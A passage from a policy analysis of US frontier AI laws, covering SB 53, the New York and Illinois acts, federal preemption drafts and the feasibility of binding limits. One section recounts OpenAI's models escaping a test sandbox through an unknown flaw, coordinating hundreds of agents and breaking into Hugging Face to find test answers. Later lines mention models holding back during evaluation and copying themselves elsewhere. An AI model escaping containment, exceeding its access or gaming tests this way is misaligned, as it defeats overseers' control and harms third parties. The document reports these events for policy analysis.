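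The result also depends on the year the count ends. The Toxics Release Inventory had led to no limit by 1989, nor had trans-fat labels by 2012 or ship reporting by 2022. FDA's final decision on trans fat came twelve years after the labeling rule, and the Modern Slavery Act is only eleven years old.

Five cases are also too few to show which feature matters most. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those, so several explanations will fit equally well. None of the simple explanations fits the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. The program had usable numbers, an agency with authority and no bar on stricter rules, but no cap followed.

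## What followed the first AI transparency laws

It is too early to judge the frontier AI laws as conclusively as those on trans fat or ship emissions, since California's has been in force for less than a year. But if the critics are right that legislators and advocates who have just passed a disclosure law will have little time left for anything stronger, the effect should appear quickly, so the events of 2024 to 2026 offer a first test.

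| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California |
| June 2025 | His working group publishes its final report |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the first RAISE Act, with a ban on some releases |
| February 2026 | The White House opposes Utah's HB 286, which dies in the state Senate |
| March 2026 | New York replaces the ban with reporting duties |
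| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act; the Illinois legislature passes SB 315 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | US senators debate a power to block releases; Sanders and Casar introduce their ban; Newsom signs two bills on outside verification |
| October 2026 | Anthropic asks California to let courts block dangerous models |
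| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety procedures before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53 lacks all four requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

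In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. Critics of disclosure laws make the same argument about SB 53. The fear of false reassurance can evidently help defeat binding limits as well as reporting requirements.

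Three academics, including Fei-Fei Li, who had lobbied against SB 1047, led the working group that followed Newsom's veto of the bill. Observers were surprised by how closely the principles in its draft report matched the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). By then, Wiener had introduced SB 53 as little more than a whistleblower bill. In July 2025, after the final report came out, he added the transparency duties and announced the change with the words "No liability".

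The July version of SB 53 still contained one strong check, a requirement for yearly outside audits. The audits would have started in 2030 to give a small auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the requirement about a week before Transformer published *SB 53 might actually pass* that September.

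SB 53 could not have displaced SB 1047, which had failed a year earlier. At most, it could have displaced a stronger bill in 2025, perhaps one that kept the audits. Pressure from companies seems a better explanation for the lack of such a bill than complacency or a shortage of time. The Los Angeles Times article *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reports that technology companies spent millions of dollars on lobbying and threatened to leave the state. But its main example is a bill on children's chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of why the audits disappeared.

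Companies also fought the weaker bill, SB 53. Albergotti (2025) writes in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that they saw it as the start of a slippery slope. OpenAI warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to a 1970 environmental law that began as a simple requirement and grew into a source of long legal battles. Companies would have had reason to welcome a disclosure law if they had expected it to protect them from limits. Anthropic did support SB 53, but said the bill would formalize what it and other developers already did.

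### New York and Illinois

Singer and his co-writers credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Whether that influence helped or hurt efforts to pass binding limits depends on the state.

California's transparency law probably weakened binding limits in New York, because legislators there drew on its text when they replaced the state's ban on dangerous releases. This is the best evidence from AI regulation that a disclosure law can take the place of a limit. New York's final law is a little stricter than California's but much weaker than the law it replaced.

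Illinois went further than both by requiring yearly audits. The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). By June 9, the bill had passed the legislature and was waiting for the governor's signature (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). He signed it on July 6. The attack on Hugging Face came later that month, so it cannot have prompted the audit requirement.

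California was moving in the same direction before the summer. Wiener predicted in February that audits could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 813, a bill to create a state commission on AI safety standards, had passed the Senate 31 to 7 before the Assembly privacy committee took it up on July 1. A bill on registering AI auditors was before the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. This work suggests that legislators remained interested in frontier AI after passing SB 53.

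OpenAI's conduct also partly fits the defenders' expectation that companies will accept a stricter duty more readily once they have built systems to meet the first one. In 2025 it complained about the burden of separate state rules. In 2026 it endorsed SB 315, and on the day the Illinois House passed the bill it published a governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

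However, OpenAI also wanted uniform rules, and it may have accepted audits to get them. One of its representatives told an Illinois Senate committee in April that matching laws in the three states could "create a de facto national direction of travel". The audits were also a modest concession, since the auditor checks a company only against its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, wanted the next law to have outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release.

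By July 2026, legislators were still working on frontier AI, but on better ways to check companies' promises, not on limits. This contradicts the strong form of the attention argument, in which a disclosure law ends legislative debate, but is consistent with a narrower version, in which the first law sets the terms and later bills improve on it without questioning its approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes state bills converging on published safety frameworks, including proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts.

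### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the clearest case of a notice law replacing a stricter one. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, home, loan, insurance or school place, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. The act required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

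This history only partly supports the critics. Colorado passed the stricter law first, so no earlier disclosure law had weakened support for it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had challenged the act in court, and Colorado rewrote it before any judge ruled. The lawsuits and the expense of defending against them are a more likely cause of the rewrite than a belief among legislators that they had done enough. The act also dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk, so its fate is weak evidence of how a limit on frontier models would fare.

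Still, the option of a notice law may have made the retreat easier. A legislature that replaces an AI law with notices does not have to explain why it no longer regulates AI, as it would if it repealed the law outright. New York's legislature made a similar exchange in March. In both states the disclosure law did harm by offering a respectable substitute for a stricter rule that had already passed. Most critics worry instead about disclosure laws that pass first.

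### The disclosure bill that the White House called "unfixable"

The feasibility argument for disclosure laws depends on their being much easier to pass than limits. Utah's HB 286 is a useful test of this because the bill was similar to SB 53 and its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a Republican state.

Utah's proposal would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue, but none of these provisions would have let the state stop a model.

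On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had no opponents in its House committee but died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

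The case weakens the claim that disclosure is the easy step. A sponsor gains nothing by asking for less if a reporting bill meets the same opposition as a limit. But the White House had spent months trying to override state AI laws of many kinds, so its letter is better evidence of its view of state legislation than of its view of disclosure. It also had influence over Republican senators in Utah that it lacked in Illinois, where a Democratic legislature passed a stricter bill in May with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. How easily a disclosure bill passes seems to depend on who can block it. Fiefia's win suggests that sponsoring a disclosure bill did him no great harm with Republican voters, though primaries depend on many issues and nobody has shown that AI decided this one.

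### The attack that nobody had to report

The July 2026 incident that Sanders and Casar cited for their ban began while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's account in KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

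The public learned of the intrusion because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible. SB 53 played no part in the disclosure. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, since nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes controlled tests. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

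Independent investigators examined the attack on OpenAI's terms. They could look at only an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. A legally binding audit requirement might have removed those restrictions.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible for its reporting and audit requirements, but a duty to have safety procedures would not by itself have revealed a software flaw that nobody knew about. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by roughly two years. If that is right, the veto caused the delay, and critics of transparency-first laws would have to blame it more than the weaker law the governor signed later.

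Calls for limits became much more common after the attack. In late August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could breach a third party's security (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Headlines called this a reversal, but the company's 2025 letter to Newsom never named SB 53 (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*), so it is fairer to call the request a change of emphasis.

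In early September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly urged the leading developers to negotiate a verified agreement on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying they did not see such an agreement as a replacement for government action. US senators from both parties discussed letting the government block unsafe releases, but Congress recessed for the election without acting.

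Anthropic asked for more than the other companies did. In an October 15 letter to Newsom, it said that the government "should be able to ask a court to block" a model that a review had found to pose a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would report dangers to the state's Attorney General, who could seek a court order against a model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI's letter supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but did not propose a government power to block a model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026).

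### Did anyone use the reports?

The defenders' case predicts that facts disclosed under a transparency law will turn up in later bills and hearings. None of the hearing papers, bill analyses and sponsors' statements discussed here cites one. They draw on other sources:

- The background paper for an Assembly hearing on AI and cybersecurity, from the Assembly privacy committee, cites announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI.
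- Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin opened a hearing by referring to incidents that companies had reported in recent months, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. The companies had disclosed them publicly, and the incidents known from that summer fell outside SB 53's reporting rules.
- Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, pointed to an attack on a water utility, a mass shooting that he described as inspired by AI, and Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public.

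This is weaker evidence against the defenders than it looks. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send that summary to the legislature and the governor, according to the text at Counsel Stack, but it may contain little. If no company had a reportable incident in 2026, a reader could conclude that all was well or that the reporting threshold is far too high, and after the summer most California legislators would probably conclude the second.

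The transparency reports that companies publish with new models are harder to assess because some developers issued similar documents before SB 53. A fair test would count only facts that a company left out of its earlier reports and included once the law applied.

Although SB 53 was weak, it also gave legislators and companies a specific gap to argue about, a benefit that defenders rarely mention. Because the law existed, an official had to explain in public why the state had received no report of the attack. According to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, a second Assembly hearing examined the law's results on October 27, and Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills when the legislature returned. OpenAI framed its request as amendments to the law.

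Newsom's office also used SB 53 as an excuse. When Mission Local asked in September 2026 about his veto of SB 1047, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53. Critics warn about this kind of reassurance. But SB 53 did not stop Newsom from considering further measures, since he also signed an executive order that month asking for proposals that included emergency shutdowns.

### Incidents, elections or laws

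The timing suggests that the incidents caused the turn toward limits. In the ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, the states that had passed frontier laws added outside checks and dropped a limit. In the three months after the attack, OpenAI, Anthropic, Newsom and a group of senators proposed or discussed new controls on dangerous models. No SB 53 filing that could explain the change became public in between.

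The November elections cannot explain proposals made in August, September and October, except where politicians were already responding to voters. The elections may have more effect on which proposals pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and that they took full control of six more state governments. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and a voter angry about a data center's electricity use may have no opinion on releasing dangerous models.

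If the incidents were the main cause, neither side gets much support. Disclosure laws did not stop attention from returning after alarming incidents, and they did not cause the alarm. But critics can still argue that the laws affect how legislators respond. A legislature with a frontier statute can answer the next incident by lowering a reporting threshold, while one without such a statute must first decide what to forbid.

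Comparing states could test whether disclosure laws weaken the response to an attack. If they do, bills that would let officials stop a release should increase less in the states that have such laws. California, New York and Illinois, which have them, learned of the Hugging Face attack in the same weeks as Michigan and Massachusetts, where legislators had proposed frontier bills but not passed them. Researchers should compare the change since July 2026 in each state rather than total bills, because California introduces more AI bills than Michigan in any year. Five states are too few for a statistical test, and those that legislated first may differ in other ways, but a large gap in either direction would be informative.

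The package that Bauer-Kahan promised will offer more direct evidence. The bill analyses will show whether legislators rely on the state's summary of incident reports or only on the Hugging Face attack. The text of the bills will show whether SB 53's definitions made a limit easier to write, as the emissions reports did for the methane charge. If the package contains a limit, the debate will show whether opponents cite SB 53 as a reason to vote no. That would be the strongest evidence if it came from legislators who had not opposed earlier AI bills.

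The period after that may be more revealing, because public alarm tends to fade. If a limit passed after the alarm had died down, and its sponsors cited what companies had been forced to report, that would be strong evidence for the defenders. If California instead uses the months after the attack to widen SB 53's reporting rules, and demand for limits then weakens, the critics will be able to argue that the disclosure law displaced a stronger one when it had the best chance of passing. OpenAI's August request, which asks for more monitoring but not for a power to stop releases, would lead to that outcome if the legislature adopted it and went no further.

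## Federal preemption: when a disclosure law bars stronger ones

Congress could override whatever California's legislature adopts next year, because valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. Whether a federal disclosure act would bar stronger state laws, as critics fear, depends mostly on its wording.

### Ceilings and floors

A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves states free to require more. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for example, and many states have set a higher one.

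Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect on July 1, 2016. Four weeks later, President Obama signed a weaker federal law that barred states from keeping their own labeling rules and let companies disclose the same fact through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The 1965 act on cigarette warnings had also replaced a stronger disclosure law with a weaker one.

Courts can also find preemption when Congress has not mentioned it, if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one. A federal AI law could therefore displace state rules that its preemption clause does not cover.

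### Pressure without a statute

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then tried other means of limiting state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

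In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has consistently argued that the administration has no power to erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Butler is right that an executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that a federal statute or the Constitution already forbids the state law. But the pressure can work without a ruling, since Colorado rewrote its act while the lawsuits were pending. Only a federal statute would legally close off stronger state laws, because a state can outlast a lawsuit or a hostile administration.

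### The June draft: a three-year freeze

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not those on how people use or deploy them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have written voluntary standards (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

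Trahan's office said that California's law on training-data summaries would be preempted, and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call found no difference in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft took over many of the states' safety provisions, so "federalized" was partly accurate. But a state cannot later strengthen a law that Congress has copied and preempted.

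Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. On June 16, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze and predicting that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. Their fear is plausible because development and deployment are hard to separate. If a state required chatbots to refuse certain requests, a company could argue that the rule regulates development because complying would require retraining the model.

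Industry groups joined labor and civil society groups in opposing the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Five weeks after the draft's release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Congress had enacted the freeze in June, California could not have responded to the attack with new rules for model development until 2029.

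### The FRONTIER Act: audits, emergency orders and a narrower ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of part of the draft on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Tier | Companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
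| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The bill goes further than the state laws in two ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year, whereas SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds. The verification organizations would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether it keeps its promises.

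The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous commercial or medical promise could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster.

The bill also contains a binding limit. If a verification organization finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, in two stages:

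1. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Unless the company raises a constitutional claim, no court can intervene at this stage.
2. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding each time, and the company can challenge it in federal court.

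A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison. In the earlier example of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the Secretary could stop the June release but would not have to, because the bill never requires an order.

Under Section 9(b), states could not "adopt or enforce" rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws, since the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. The sponsors narrowed the June draft's freeze to these three subjects and made it permanent.

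The clause treats possible state limits differently:

- *Licensing.* A state could not require approval before release. The area of audits and verification includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification" or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.
- *An outright ban.* New York's original ban on releases that pose an "unreasonable risk" is not obviously a rule about transparency, audits or reporting, so a state might be able to adopt one like it. Companies would probably argue that it conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders. They could also point out that the bill's protection for state rules on deployers and users excludes rules that place obligations on developers over the release of models.
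- *Lawsuits.* State laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence law, would survive. The licensed verification organizations, however, would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm unless they had committed willful misconduct.

If that reading is right, a state could prohibit dangerous releases but not require the reports that would help it discover them. State attorneys general could partly make up for this by opting in to receive the federal audits and incident reports, and they could sue over violations of the federal duties.

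The bill leaves two smaller gaps. First, the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Second, companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, but Section 9 has no delayed start, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules before the federal ones applied. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

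Several safety advocates welcomed the bill in the same collection of comments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Sponsors choose favorable remarks for their press releases, but Bullock and others also listed flaws. Co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). By late August, he was asking for a September committee vote and for added language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He wanted more than a bill built largely on reporting and audits, though he is only one legislator and was responding to the Hugging Face attack.

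### Anthropic's October draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, attacked it three days later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes four main criticisms:

1. Outside evaluators would certify themselves, without licenses or standards. Bullock expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.
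2. The Commerce Department could not block a model by its own order. It would have to ask a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have no matching instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
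3. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.
4. The bill would displace the three state frontier laws and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its security rules and its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. But he fears that enacting the draft could close the policy window when stronger state laws are near.

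The fourth criticism is awkward for Anthropic, which had asked Governor Newsom the day before to let California's courts block dangerous models. If Hashim reads the clause correctly, the federal draft would have overridden the power the company wanted the state to create. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Careless drafting could explain the contradiction, but his reply does not show what the company had intended.

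A stronger defense of the court requirement than Cimino's short reply is that a minister or secretary who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company the administration dislikes. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", although he and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz think the company has put protecting itself first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary acting in bad faith could keep a product off the market for weeks before a judge heard most of the company's objections. Requiring a judge's approval first prevents this, but it also delays action when the danger is real.

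That defense does not justify the lack of standards. Courts could review an agency's rules for evaluators as they review its other rules, so a company worried about abuse has less reason to deny the agency any power to write them. The following month, Amodei published his own proposals for binding federal legislation.

### Trahan's November outline: a floor

Trahan changed the preemption clause two weeks after Democrats won the midterm elections. Under the outline she released on November 19, the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by November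 29.

A floor would answer most of the critics' fears about legal closure, but courts or officials would need a way to decide which state laws are "more protective". With the minimum wage, they only compare two numbers, but a state AI law might require faster incident reports while defining incidents more narrowly. Federal health privacy rules, which also leave stricter state rules in place, list criteria for comparing individual provisions. If the FRONTIER Act did the same, a state could keep its stricter provisions even if the rest of its law was weaker. The Act would also have to make clear that a ban on dangerous releases counts as more protective than a reporting duty, and not as a different kind of rule that the floor doesn't protect.

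### Where the bills stand

No federal bill on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Another House bill would set a limit more directly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.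 The bill is in committee. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 set up voluntary reviews instead and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

A federal law can block federal limits as well as state ones, and the two House bills might interfere with each other in this way. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to the section on those orders. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, a developer could argue that the National Security Agency had no power to hold back the developer's most dangerous models.

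The new Congress will be friendlier to a floor, but Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto the bill. A ceiling would have to pass a House that Democrats control. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers on a preemption panel at a Washington conference on December 1 doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. The third expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

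### One national standard or many state laws

The best argument for a single standard is that companies release frontier models everywhere at once. If one state bans a model, its developer may have to withhold or change it for the whole country, although people in other states had no vote on the ban. States also lack the federal government's intelligence agencies, classified information and power to make treaties. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, told the conference that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

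Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, added that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. Some online safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would use to do it. Schruers said such inconsistencies burden smaller businesses most and may lead them to withdraw from some states.

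CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act. CCIA counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025, but only three states have broad frontier safety laws, which share much of their wording and apply to few companies. The claim that state laws form an expensive patchwork is therefore weakest for frontier safety, the area that Section 9 covers.

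States reply that they have acted and Congress has not. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" that let federal lawmakers see which rules work. California, New York and Illinois are now trying different deadlines and methods of checking companies. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A mistaken state law affects mainly one state's rules and can prompt other states to write better ones, but a federal ceiling set too low applies everywhere until Congress corrects it.

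Butler proposed, as a compromise, that Congress match the strongest state protections and that courts settle the remaining direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. States would keep the power to write their own laws but have less reason to use it. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective", which leaves some room for agreement. Companies would still face the risk that a state goes further, and a limit on releases is the kind of state law they would most want to prevent.

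### When a disclosure law closes the way to limits

A federal disclosure law closes the way to binding limits if it meets three conditions together:

1. It sets a ceiling that covers limits as well as reports. If a ceiling covers only reporting, states can still prohibit dangerous releases, although they may struggle to enforce the ban.
2. No federal authority can tighten the rules or stop a model. If an agency has that power, the country can still get a limit without a new statute.
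3. The ceiling has no expiry date. A ceiling that lapses returns the power to the states, and gives Congress a reason to revisit the subject beforehand.

If all three hold, only another act of Congress can produce a limit.

| Proposal | Stricter state rules barred | Federal power to tighten rules or stop a model | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Rules on developing models | Voluntary standards | Three years |
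| FRONTIER Act, July | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Yearly review of framework requirements, emergency orders | None |
| Anthropic's draft, October | The state frontier laws and any suspension of a model | No power to set standards, but the department may ask a court to block a model | None in Hashim's account |
| Trahan's outline, November | None | Depends on the full text | Matters little, because stricter state rules survive |

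Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It would block general rules about which models are too dangerous, but a court could still stop a single model. The June draft would have blocked state rules on development for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would permanently prevent states from improving on its reporting and audit duties, but its emergency orders are themselves a limit.

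If a later Secretary never used those orders, the ceiling would remain, and a state that thought the Secretary was ignoring a dangerous model could not require an audit or demand its own reports. A clause suspending the ceiling whenever the department missed its rulemaking deadlines or stopped licensing verification organizations would guard against this. Neither the July text nor the published descriptions of Trahan's outline include such a clause.

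## Can binding limits on frontier AI be written now?

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require someone to be able to determine that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Defenders of transparency-first laws doubt that the science is ready for rules like this, while many critics think legislators already know enough. Whether binding limits can be written now depends on the limit, because some require much more knowledge than others. Police need to measure speed to enforce a speed limit, but not to enforce a rule against driving through a red light.

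### What each limit needs someone to measure

One possible rule would bar a company from releasing any model that can break into well-defended networks. To enforce it, an official would have to find out the most the model can do, which takes skilled testers, realistic targets and some assurance that the model is not holding back. Another rule could bar the company from testing models with hacking skills on computers with any connection to the internet. An inspector could check that by looking at how the computers are connected.

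| Kind of limit | Example | What an official must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | No release above a set level of danger without matching safeguards | The most the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold |
| Cap on pace | No more than a set improvement each year | How much better one model is than another |
| Waiting period | A new model may not help build its successor for some months | When training ended, and what the model has worked on since |
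| Security standard | Model weights stay on restricted machines | Who can reach the weights |
| Containment rule | Agents under test have no route to the internet | How the test machines are connected |
| Power to stop a model | An authority may suspend a release | Enough about one model to justify one order |

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that a containment rule could guard against flaws regulators cannot foresee. No regulator could have listed in advance the flaw through which OpenAI's models escaped, but a rule against any live connection would have banned the package-fetching service that contained it. OpenAI could instead have copied the packages onto the isolated machines beforehand, though this would have made its tests slower and less realistic.

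In September, Representative Ted Lieu asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to certify that the company can turn off its models and agents, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Outsiders could check this promise too, because the company can demonstrate a shutdown in a drill. But a drill would not prove that the company could stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

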